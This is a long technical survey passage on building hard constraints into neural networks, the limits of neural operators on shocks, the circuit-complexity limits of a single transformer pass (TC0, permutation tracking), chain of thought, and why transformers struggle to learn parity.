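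Raising $\mu$ makes training harder. The loss curves $1+3\mu$ times as steeply in the direction that changes the total as in the directions that don't, so with $\mu=100$ gradient descent needs steps about 300 times smaller to stay stable. By contrast, a penalty on the absolute excess, $\mu|r|$, brings the total to exactly 9 once $\mu$ reaches 2, provided training can set each prediction freely. In a network, however, all the predictions share the same weights, and the penalty acts only on the training inputs.

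The size of the leftover violation also has little physical meaning, because it depends on arbitrary choices of scale and weight. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) makes this point about a stability condition in control. In the tank example, measuring the excess in millilitres instead of litres would multiply the penalty by a million.

Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (*Πnet*, 2025) add that some problems have no solution once a penalty replaces the constraint. For example, the largest $y$ that satisfies $y\le1$ is 1. But if we instead maximise $y$ and subtract a penalty of $\mu(y-1)$ when $y$ exceeds 1, then $y$ grows without limit whenever $\mu$ is below 1.

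### Restoring the total exactly

A projection moves the network's raw prediction $z$ to the nearest point that satisfies the rule. For the tanks, it minimises $\|y-z\|^2$ subject to $y_1+y_2+y_3=9$. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives $2(y_i-z_i)+\nu=0$ with the same $\nu$ for every output, so all three outputs move by the same amount $t$. Starting from $(3,4,5)$, the total requires $12+3t=9$. Hence $t=-1$ and the corrected prediction is $(2,3,4)$, the point that the penalty approaches as $\mu$ grows. For several linear equations $Ay=b$ with independent rows, the formula is

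$$y = z - A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}(Az-b)$$

If the rule is true, projection never increases the squared error. Suppose the tanks really held $(2,4,3)$. Projecting $(3,4,5)$ to $(2,3,4)$ reduces the squared error from 5 to 2. This drop equals the squared excess divided by the number of tanks, $3^2/3$. Individual outputs can get worse, as the middle one does here.

Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025) prove in *ENFORCE* that projecting two points onto the solution set of a system of linear equations never increases the distance between them. Projection doesn't move a target that already satisfies the equations, so a network within $\varepsilon$ of the target is still within $\varepsilon$ after projection. Adding the projection therefore doesn't reduce the network's ability to approximate functions that satisfy the equations.

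*End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) presents ProbHardE2E, which generalises this in two ways. First, it allows unequal weights, so less certain predictions can take more of the correction. If the three predictions have variances of 1, 1 and 4, they can share the excess in those proportions, and $(3,4,5)$ becomes $(2.5,3.5,3)$. Second, it projects the whole forecast distribution. Three independent forecasts with variance 1 become three forecasts with variance ⅔ and covariances of −⅓. The variance of their total is then zero, so every sample adds up to 9. Utkarsh and colleagues report squared errors on physics equations and time series up to 15 times lower than those of the methods they compared it with.

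### Projection layers for limits

Limits need a correction that switches on only when the prediction breaks them. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, add such a correction as a final layer and train the network through it. For an input $x$, a raw output $f(x)$ and limits $b^l(x)\le A(x)y\le b^u(x)$, the layer returns

$$f + A^+\big[\max(0,\,b^l-Af)-\max(0,\,Af-b^u)\big], \qquad A^+=A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$$

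It moves the value of each broken constraint exactly to its limit and leaves the values of the others unchanged. If the total's upper and lower limits are both 9, this again turns $(3,4,5)$ into $(2,3,4)$.

Min and Azizan prove that if the original networks can approximate every continuous function, networks with this layer can approximate every continuous function that obeys the limits. The proof needs four conditions:

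- the inputs come from a closed and bounded region
- at least one output satisfies the limits for every input
- $A(x)$ changes continuously with $x$
- the rows of $A(x)$ are linearly independent, so there can't be more rows than outputs.

These conditions bound the norm of $A^+$, which limits the size of the correction. Because the target obeys the limits, a raw output close to the target can violate them only slightly, and the correction is at most the size of the violation times the norm of $A^+$. If two rows of $A$ became nearly parallel, that norm could grow large enough to turn a tiny violation into a huge correction. Like the universal approximation theorem, the result shows only that a suitable network exists.

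Min and Azizan compared the layer with a plain network and a penalty on three tasks. In the curve-fitting task, a function had to avoid certain regions. In the optimisation task, a network learned to solve problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 limits. A conventional solver reached an objective of −14.28 on these problems (lower is better). In the third task, a simulated vehicle had to steer around two obstacles.

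| Task and measure | Plain network | Penalty | HardNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve: mean squared error | 1.85 | 2.36 | 0.16 |
| Curve: largest violation | 3.16 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Optimisation: objective | −27.43 | −13.13 | −14.10 |
| Optimisation: largest violation | 15.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Steering: cost | 422 | 480 | 519 |
| Steering: largest violation | 158 | 6.9 | 0 |

The plain network's objective of −27.43 looks better than the solver's only because its answers break the constraints. In the steering task, full compliance made HardNet's cost about 8 per cent higher than with the penalty. HardNet did much better in curve fitting because the constraints gave it information about a region without data. The training inputs lay between −1.2 and 1.2, while the test ran from −2 to 2, and the penalty applied only at the training points. More examples from the missing region would probably have helped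 the other networks too.

HardNet took 6.7 milliseconds on the optimisation test set, compared with 0.4 for the penalty network and 1,182 for the solver. Training HardNet took 1,344 seconds, compared with 78 for the penalty network.

In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) remove the condition on the rows of $A(x)$. When the raw output breaks a constraint, their layer goes through subsets of the constraints and, for each subset, finds a point where all its constraints hold with equality. It discards points that break any other constraint and returns the remaining point closest to the raw output. They prove that at least one point remains whenever some output satisfies all the constraints, and that the networks can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraints.

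One optimisation test had more constraints than outputs, so HardNet's theorem did not apply. HardNet's outputs violated nearly all the equations by small amounts, while CAffNet's violated none. But CAffNet can have to check up to $2^m-1$ subsets of $m$ constraints. It took 1,298 milliseconds on 1,000 problems, compared with 1.8 for HardNet and about 25,700 for a conventional solver. Its output can also jump when the closest point changes, which matters if the output steers a machine.

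Πnet avoids the subsets by approaching the nearest allowed point in repeated steps. It works whenever the set of allowed outputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each step combines a correction for the equations with one for the limits. After any finite number of steps, the equations hold exactly, but the limits may hold only approximately. Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on problems with up to 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 limits. It solved the vast majority with violations below 0.001 and objectives within 5 per cent of the best. Min and Azizan give an approximation guarantee for exact projection onto convex sets, and Πnet's output approaches that projection as the number of steps grows.

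Projection can also cause optimisation error. If a single output must not exceed 9, raw outputs of 10 and 20 both become 9. A small change to either raw output then doesn't change the loss, so training gets no signal from that example even if the right answer is 5. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, avoid this with a layer that smoothly maps all raw outputs into the interior of the allowed set, so different raw outputs always give different results. They prove that the layer preserves the approximation guarantee, but it can only approach answers on the boundary, where many constrained problems have their best solution.

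Adding a projection after training avoids these flat regions, but it can spoil the behaviour the network learned. When Zhao and colleagues did this with a simulated robot, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

Nonlinear rules are harder to enforce. ENFORCE replaces the rule with a linear approximation near the current prediction, moves the prediction to the nearest point that satisfies the approximation, and repeats. If the output must be a vector of length 1 and the network returns one of length 2, the length goes from 2 to 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003. The method stops when the violation falls below a chosen tolerance. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann guarantee success only when the raw prediction starts close enough to satisfying the rule. In this example, the method has no direction to move in if the raw output is exactly zero.

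### Fixed shapes and moving shocks

Some physical systems do expose a representational barrier. An operator network takes a whole function as its input and returns another, such as the pressure along a tube now and a moment later. In DeepONet, a common design, the output for an input function $u$ at position $y$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{p}\beta_k(u)\,\tau_k(y)$$

After training, the network uses the same $p$ shapes $\tau_k$ for every input and varies only the amount of each. Researchers call this linear reconstruction. It suits smooth solutions better than shock waves, which are sudden jumps that can appear anywhere.

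If a wave is 1 on half of a circle and −1 on the other half, at a random position, the best fixed shapes for approximating it with a weighted sum are sines and cosines. With 2 of them, the approximation misses 19 per cent of the wave's squared size on average, with 40 about 1 per cent, and with 400 about 0.1 per cent. No choice of coefficients does better, however much data a network learns from. A network that could slide a single shape along the circle would need only that shape, because the wave is completely described by its position.

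Lanthaler, Hadorn and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear Reconstruction for Operator Learning of PDEs with Discontinuities*, prove that DeepONet's average absolute error is at least $C/p$ on two standard problems, where $p$ is the number of shapes it combines and $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem. The problems are a box-shaped wave moving at constant speed and Burgers' equation, a simple model in which smooth waves steepen into shocks. They also prove that two nonlinear designs are not limited by this bound. Shift-DeepONet lets the input move and stretch each shape, and the Fourier neural operator passes the function through several nonlinear layers. For shocks in Burgers' equation, both can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with a size that grows only with the square of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

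Their experiments measured the median relative error:

| Test | DeepONet | Shift-DeepONet | Fourier neural operator | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving box wave | 7.95% | 2.76% | 0.71% | 11.6% |
| Burgers' equation | 28.5% | 7.83% | 1.57% | 23.2% |
| Shock tube | 4.22% | 2.76% | 1.56% | 8.83% |
| Two-dimensional gas flow | 0.89% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.19% |

The order of the first three designs fits the theory, but the convolutional network also did badly on the first three tests, even though it does not build its output from a short list of fixed shapes. Some of DeepONet's error may likewise come from limited data or training. Lanthaler and colleagues analysed only approximation error and left the other parts of the error to future work. A later variant, *R-adaptive DeepONet* (2024), reduces an upper bound on the error due to the fixed shapes, though this does not by itself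 show that the error falls.

### A wrong rule sets its own floor

Building a rule into a model removes every function that breaks the rule from the model class, including the correct function if the rule is wrong. Suppose the tanks hold 9.6 litres in total, but a projection layer forces the total to 9. The best prediction is 0.2 litres too low for each tank, a total squared error of 0.12 that no amount of data removes. With a penalty of $\mu=1$ instead, accurate data would raise the predicted total to 9.15 and reduce the squared error to 0.0675. A soft constraint can therefore be the better choice when a rule is only approximately true.

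Building the wrong symmetry into a network sets the same kind of minimum error. An invariant network gives the same answer for an input and its transformed versions, such as a picture and its mirror image. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) calculate the lowest error such a network can reach. In classification, the network does best by giving all versions of an input the label with the highest total probability across them, and it misclassifies the versions with other labels. In one of their examples, the symmetry pairs two inputs that have different labels and make up 30 and 40 per cent of the data, so every invariant classifier is wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. In regression, as in the example of steering left or right around an obstacle, the best single answer is the average of the correct answers for all the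 versions, and the remaining mean squared error is the variance of those answers.

Wang and colleagues tested the bounds on printed digits, using a network whose output did not change when an image was reflected or given a quarter turn. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so the network should get at most half of the 6s and 9s right. These digits make up a fifth of the cases, which put its predicted accuracy at no more than 90 per cent. It reached 92.5 per cent, compared with 96.6 for an ordinary convolutional network. They suggest that it beat the bound because a turned 9 is not quite a 6 in some fonts, which would mean that the symmetry was not completely wrong. The loss of accuracy was concentrated in those two digits, with 63 per cent accuracy on 6s and 76 per cent on 9s.

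In a robot experiment, the policy could only respond to a mirrored scene with a mirrored action, which is right for stacking blocks but wrong for pushing a red block left and a yellow one right. If a fraction $c$ of the tasks is stacking, the theory gives a maximum success rate of $0.5+0.5c$, and the policy's results were close to that maximum. An ordinary network without this constraint did about equally well for any mix of tasks.

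A symmetry can also reduce performance without contradicting any data. Wang and colleagues coloured the two sides of the robot's workspace in different shades of grey, so the mirror image of a real scene never occurred. The symmetric policy could tell left from right only by learning the shades. It succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.5 per cent for the ordinary network. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) had earlier suggested that this kind of symmetry might help.

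Building a symmetry into a small model class can make a task impossible. Wang and colleagues give an example of four points in three dimensions that a linear classifier can separate by the sign of their third coordinate. If the classifier must treat each point and its reflection in that coordinate as the same, it can't use the sign. It then faces the exclusive-or problem in the other two coordinates and can classify at most three of the four points correctly.

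## What can a transformer not compute in one pass?

Some tasks take many steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, carries out only a fixed number of steps for each word it produces. This limits it in much the same way as the network following a zigzag line with more and more turns. A given transformer may handle short inputs, but on some tasks it fails beyond a certain length, whatever its weights.

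A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, attention compares the list at one position with the lists at other positions and takes a weighted average of them. A small ordinary network combines this average with the original list. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass.

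A model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of computation, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. A longer prompt adds work to each round, but the hardware can do that work for all positions at once, which makes transformers fast to train. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) suggests that this parallelism also limits what a transformer can compute in one pass, and that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

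### Two classes of shallow circuit

Complexity theorists study parallel computation with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a task for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length $n$.

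The class TC0 contains the tasks that such a family can solve with the same depth for every $n$ and a size that grows only polynomially, for example in proportion to $n^2$ or $n^3$. The gates are threshold gates, which can take any number of inputs and check whether at least (or at most) $k$ of them are 1. A single gate can therefore compute whether most of a million bits are 1.

In NC1, gates take at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$. For an input of a million bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 20. Every task in TC0 is also in NC1, because a circuit of logarithmic depth can do the counting that a threshold gate does. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 also contains tasks outside TC0, but no one has proved this.

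### Why one pass stays within TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that TC0 circuits can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass, assuming that the list of numbers at each position takes up at most $c\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a constant. Such a list has at most $2^{c\log_2 n}=n^c$ possible values. A circuit can therefore compute any function of the list using a lookup table with one entry per value, which takes polynomial size and depth 3. With $n=1{,}000$ and $c=2$, the list has about 20 bits and the table has about a million entries.

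The circuit for one layer has five stages:

1. Look up how strongly each position attends to each other position, for all pairs at once (depth 3).
2. For each position, add up these strengths (depth $d_\oplus$).
3. Look up what each position contributes, which is its list multiplied by its share of the total strength (depth 3).
4. Add up the contributions (depth $d_\oplus$).
5. Look up the output of the small network (depth 3).

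Here $d_\oplus$ is the depth of a threshold circuit that adds $n$ numbers with rounding, and it does not depend on $n$. With three more levels to encode the input, a transformer with $d$ layers needs a circuit of depth

$$3+(9+2d_\oplus)\,d$$

This depth stays the same however long the input is.

The argument depends on limited precision. If a list could hold $n$ bits, its table would need $2^n$ entries. Earlier papers proved that transformers with infinite precision can carry out any computation, but real models typically store each number in 16 or 32 bits, so limited precision is the more realistic assumption.

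The theorem gives an upper bound on what transformers can compute. It does not establish whether they can solve every task in TC0, although Merrill and Sabharwal construct transformers that can evaluate any TC0 circuit when the prompt includes a full description of the circuit.

### Following five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone keeps swapping two of them.

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
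|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 1 and 4 | D C E B A |

Finding the final order requires permutation composition, which means applying one rearrangement after another. It is also a simple case of what *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) calls state tracking, where a text lists changes to the world and the task is to work out the result. The order of the changes matters, because doing the first two swaps in the opposite order would give C A B D E instead of B C A D E.

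Working through $n$ swaps one at a time takes $n$ steps, but combining them in pairs, with all the pairs handled at once, is faster. The last two swaps together put the cups from positions 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3 into positions 1 to 5, whatever order the cups were in before. One person could therefore work this out while another worked out the first two swaps, and they could then combine their results. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a table with $120\times120=14{,}400$ entries covers every way of combining two rearrangements. Each round halves the number of rearrangements that remain, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. The depth therefore grows with $\log n$, which places the task in NC1.

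Finishing in a fixed number of rounds is much harder. To finish 10,000 swaps in two rounds, we could combine them in groups of 100 and then combine the 100 results. But a single table for the second round would need $120^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{208}$.

Constant-depth shortcuts exist for two, three and four cups. With two cups, for example, the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and threshold gates can count swaps. Nobody knows of such a shortcut for five cups. As *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* explains, David Barrington proved in 1989 that composing permutations of five objects is NC1-complete, which means that very simple circuits can translate any task in NC1 into a sequence of such permutations. If TC0 circuits could compose these permutations at every length, they could solve every task in NC1, and the two classes would be the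 same.

Restricting the sequence to swaps does not make the problem easier, because every permutation can be written as a series of swaps, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out. For five objects, four swaps are always enough. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) shows that following objects through a video requires the same calculation.

### How much rests on a conjecture

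The barrier for the five cups exists only if TC0 and NC1 are different. Some other limits on a single pass need a weaker assumption or none at all:

| Task | One pass fails on long inputs if |
|---|---|
| Find the final order of five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Decide whether a set of allowed actions can lead from a start to a goal | No conjecture needed |
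| Compute the permanent of a matrix | No conjecture needed |

NP is the class of tasks whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. NP contains NC1, so if TC0 differs from NC1, TC0 also differs from NP. The barrier for logical formulas is therefore at least as likely to be real as the one for the cups.

The planning task in the third row is among the hardest that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Evaluating a TC0 circuit takes far less memory, and a classical theorem shows that more memory lets a computer solve more tasks.

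The permanent of a matrix is the sum of all products that take exactly one entry from each row and column. For a matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ it is $ad+bc$, whereas the determinant is $ad-bc$. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof that TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent if a very fast procedure can generate the circuits for all input lengths. Their own circuits met only a looser condition, but *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves that transformers also meet the stricter one. Transformers therefore cannot compute the permanent in one pass, and this result does not depend on any conjecture.

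For other tasks, it's unclear whether the theorem applies. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies the task of working out which concepts a student has mastered when each concept builds on others, and leaves open whether general TC0 circuits can do it.

A widely held conjecture in complexity theory can also turn out to be false. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving certain logical formulas takes exponential time in the worst case. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent because of the result.

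### A little more depth, or a negative number

Small changes to the architecture can remove the barrier for the cups. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can recognise every regular language if their depth grows in proportion to $\log n$. Regular languages are the yes-or-no tasks that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve while reading the input once. Checking whether five cups end up in a particular order is such a task, with 120 states. The layers can do the rounds of combining described above, so doubling the number of swaps adds only a fixed number of layers.

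The same depth is enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network, which fixed-depth transformers cannot do if standard conjectures hold. In the paper's experiments on regular languages, the depth transformers needed to train successfully closely matched the theory.

Another approach is to carry a state from one token to the next, as recurrent networks do. In a linear recurrent network, each token multiplies the state by a matrix, which still allows fast parallel training. But *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proves that popular state-space models, despite this recurrence, also stay within TC0. In many of them, the matrix only rescales each entry of the state separately, so applying many matrices in a row amounts to multiplying long lists of ordinary numbers, which constant-depth threshold circuits can do.

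*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) changes the matrices instead. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors that point in a particular direction. The linear network DeltaNet, for example, uses matrices of the form

$$I-\beta kk^\top$$

where $k$ is a vector of length 1 and $\beta$ normally lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the state has one entry for each cup position, and $k=(1,-1,0,0,0)/\sqrt2$. The matrix then leaves the sum of the first two entries unchanged and multiplies their difference by $1-\beta$, which is one of its eigenvalues. A swap has to reverse the sign of that difference. With $\beta$ at most 1, the matrix can shrink the difference or erase it but never reverse it. Allowing $\beta=2$ makes the eigenvalue −1, and the matrix swaps the two entries exactly. One such layer can follow any number of swaps, because the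 number of multiplications grows with the input. The change adds no weights, only a wider range for a number the network already computes.

### Writing down the intermediate steps

A chain of thought gives an ordinary transformer more steps without changing its architecture. In the cups example, the model can write the new order after every swap. Each order depends only on the previous order and the next swap, so the model can find it in one pass with a small lookup. Because every token it writes takes another pass, the number of consecutive steps grows with the number of swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem explicitly excludes models that read their own output this way.

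With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle do anything a computer can. The usual proof shows that it can simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. But most of these proofs are about idealised transformers. Many use hard attention, which ignores every position except those with the highest score, while real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Many also need the model's numbers to become more precise as the text gets longer.

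Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, prove a similar result for models closer to real ones, with softmax attention and rounded numbers. In their construction, the transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved along the tape. At regular intervals, the transformer also writes the machine's position on the tape as a binary number. To find the machine's current position, it takes the last position it wrote and adds the movements since then. It then looks back for the last token that records a symbol written at that position, and applies the machine's rule to get the next step.

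Softmax attention would normally blur this search, but if the highest score exceeds the others by a gap of at least $g$, the softmax weights for $n$ tokens differ from those of hard attention by at most $2ne^{-g}$ in total. A gap of 16 keeps this difference below 0.25 for a million tokens, and a gap of 23 does so for a billion. In earlier constructions the gap shrank as the text grew, so the network's weights would have had to become unrealistically large to compensate. Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this by using only the values −1, 0 and 1 inside the network. An extra step after each attention layer can then remove small errors by rounding every value to the nearest of the three. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

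The model, however, has to grow with the longest computation it must handle. Its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, and its number of weights grows with the cube of that logarithm. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles the logarithm, so the number of weights rises about eightfold. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, the only known construction with softmax attention and a fixed size needs exponentially many tokens.

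They also analyse a version in which the model regularly writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. The model's size then depends on how much memory the computation needs, not on how long it runs.

### Learning to search for Sudoku solutions

Brösamle and Eckstein tested both versions by training small transformers, on 20 billion tokens each, to imitate a program that solves Sudokus by trial and error, backtracking whenever it gets stuck. For models that wrote a summary after every 512 tokens of work, six layers were enough to learn the procedure, and more layers added little.

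Models of the same size without summaries had trouble with long solutions. Brösamle and Eckstein trained five of them, each with a different limit on how many tokens its training puzzles took to solve: 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384. As expected, each model failed on puzzles that took many more tokens than those it was trained on. But the model with the 16,384-token limit also did badly on puzzles that took far fewer tokens than that.

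They then tried three remedies:

| Change to the six-layer model | Effect on long solutions |
|---|---|
| Two more layers | Good accuracy up to the 16,384-token limit |
| 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | Almost none |
| Longer training | Partial improvement |

These results fit the theory, in which a longer chain of thought needs a larger model but hardly any extra precision. They don't show that six layers are too few to represent the search. Longer training reduced the error in the same model class, so at least part of the error came from optimisation. Eight layers may have been easier to train.

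A larger, 12-layer model with summaries did far better. It trained only on puzzles whose full solutions took at most 4,096 tokens, yet it solved 99.96 per cent of 10,000 random test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in the test set, which each took 1 million to 9 million tokens. Hard Sudokus take longer than easy ones but need no more memory, so the model could work in segments of the same length as in training.

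### Short inputs and whole systems

The TC0 theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out success at any particular length. Suppose each round of combining swaps takes four layers. An 80-layer transformer can then do 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps. If such a model gets the cups' positions wrong after 30 swaps, the theorem doesn't explain the failure. More likely, training did not find the solution.

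The theorem also concerns exact answers. A model can give the right answer for most inputs, or approximate the right answer, without contradicting the theorem, although Merrill and Sabharwal note that even approximate solutions are provably hard for some problems.

Most importantly, the theorem covers only a single pass, whereas current AI systems write long chains of thought, run programs and check their own proofs with other software. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Both companies supplied versions that passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

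A single pass cannot compute the permanent of large matrices. The systems still proved a theorem about the permanent, because they only had to produce a finite argument, not compute the permanent of every matrix. The theorem does not settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, because ordinary circuits may be much more powerful than circuits that can only add and multiply.

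A whole system, such as a language model that can write and run programs, still has limits, but they come from running time instead of the number of layers. The fastest known methods for computing the permanent of an $n\times n$ matrix take roughly $2^n$ operations. For a 30 × 30 matrix, that is about a billion operations, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. A 100 × 100 matrix would take about $10^{30}$ operations, far too many for any existing computer.

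## Why do models fail at tasks their architecture can express?

Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, is well within the circuit limits on a single pass. Recurrent networks learn it easily but transformers don't, and for a few years nobody knew whether this was because no suitable weights existed or because training couldn't find them.

### Hahn's limit

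*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave reason to suspect the architecture. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, but Hahn proved that a transformer with hard attention cannot take every bit of a long string into account. For any such transformer, we can fix a small share of the bits so that they attract nearly all the attention. The output then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, where $c$ does not depend on the string's length. In a long enough string, at least one of the remaining bits therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the right answer but not the transformer's, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings.

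For softmax attention, Hahn showed that flipping one bit in a string of length $n$ changes the output by at most a constant times $1/n$, provided the functions inside the network have bounded Lipschitz constants. This limit is weaker because the output can still fall on the right side of ½, though it gets closer to ½ as the string gets longer.

### A transformer built by hand

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) showed that a transformer can solve parity by writing down weights that do so. Their transformer has two layers, each with two attention heads, which are parallel attention calculations. A marker token is at position 0, the bits are at positions 1 to $n-1$, and $k$ is the number of ones.

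1. In the first layer, a head gives every position the same weight, so it computes the averages $k/n$ and $1/n$.
2. The small network at each position $i$ computes
$$\tfrac1n\big[\max(0,k-i-1)-2\max(0,k-i)+\max(0,k-i+1)\big]$$
which is $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. The difference between their averages is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if $k$ is even.

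When $n$ is even, the final score is $(-1)^{k+1}\,2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where the constant $c$ sets how strongly the two heads weight their positions over the others. For the string 10110, with $k=3$, $n=6$ and $c=1$, the score is 0.042, which gives a probability of 0.511 for "odd". For a string of 999 bits with an odd number of ones, the probability is 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no mistakes. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives another solution, with three layers.

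Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, can fix the low confidence. It subtracts the mean from each number in a list and divides the result by $\sqrt{\text{variance}+\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, this can scale up even a tiny difference enough for the network to be as confident as we like at every string length. But software sets $\varepsilon$ to a small positive number, such as 0.00001, to avoid dividing by zero, and Hahn's limit applies again for long strings.

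Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings, but none learned parity in any of the many settings they tried. Their own solution suggests why. One of its weights multiplies the count of ones and should equal exactly 1. If the string has 500 ones and this weight is 1.002, the network checks position 501 instead of 500 and gives the opposite answer. As the weight changes, the loss swings up and down so quickly that its slope gives gradient descent almost no information about where the solution is.

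### Why training avoids sensitive functions

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove that every transformer that computes parity on long strings is fragile in this way. They measure a function's sensitivity at a string by counting the single-bit flips that change the answer, then average over all strings of length $n$.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings where no single flip matters | Do transformers learn it? |
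|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | $n$ | None | Only on short strings |
| First (is the first bit a one?) | 1 | None | Yes, at moderate lengths |
| Majority (are most bits ones?) | Proportional to $\sqrt n$ | Most of them | Yes |

Suppose a transformer answers +1 or −1 and is more than 12 times as wide as it is deep, which is typical. We nudge all its weights by a small random amount. Hahn and Rofin prove that, on long enough strings, the mean squared change in its output is at least about the average sensitivity divided by $n$, however small the nudge. For parity this lower bound is 1, the same as the error of a model that always outputs zero. For the other two functions it shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

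The fragility comes from layer normalisation. To turn a difference of order $1/n$ into a full-sized answer, the network has to divide by a very small variance. The variance is that small only when the weights balance almost perfectly, and a small random change to them upsets that balance.

In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, some transformers did learn parity, but their sensitivity to nudges rose steadily with string length. For the other functions, this sensitivity was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit strings, the loss fell suddenly just as the sensitivity jumped.

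Writing down intermediate steps removes the problem. If the model writes after each bit whether the count so far is odd, each answer depends only on the previous answer and the current bit. Sensitivity to nudges then stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. A chain of thought can therefore make a task easier to learn even when a single pass would be enough in principle.

The theorem concerns the shape of the loss, not the path training takes, so it doesn't prove that gradient descent must fail. It also applies only to very long strings and to transformers in which every position can attend to every other.

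Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, ask how much of the space of possible weights computes a given function. They prove that, for long enough strings, a transformer with randomly drawn weights almost certainly has many strings on which flipping any single bit leaves its answer unchanged. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it at every length, with some fixed margin of confidence, take up zero volume in that space. Functions in general do not show this bias, since about 37 per cent of randomly chosen functions on long strings have no such string.

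However, the same theorem gives zero volume to the function First, which transformers reliably learn at moderate lengths, so zero volume in the limit is a poor guide to what training can achieve on strings of practical length. Training also doesn't draw weights at random, and gradient descent can easily get close to a minimum that lies on a line in a plane, even though the line has zero area.

Kövér and colleagues also show that when $\varepsilon$ is positive, a fixed transformer can compute a function with a fixed margin at all lengths only if the function's output stops depending on the input once strings are long enough. This is a real representational barrier, but it applies equally to tasks that transformers handle well in practice.

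### Which solutions carry over to longer inputs?

A model trained on short strings may learn a method that works only at those lengths. Researchers use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs transformers can carry out, to predict when a transformer will succeed on longer strings. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) explains that a C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position and count the earlier positions that meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false results.

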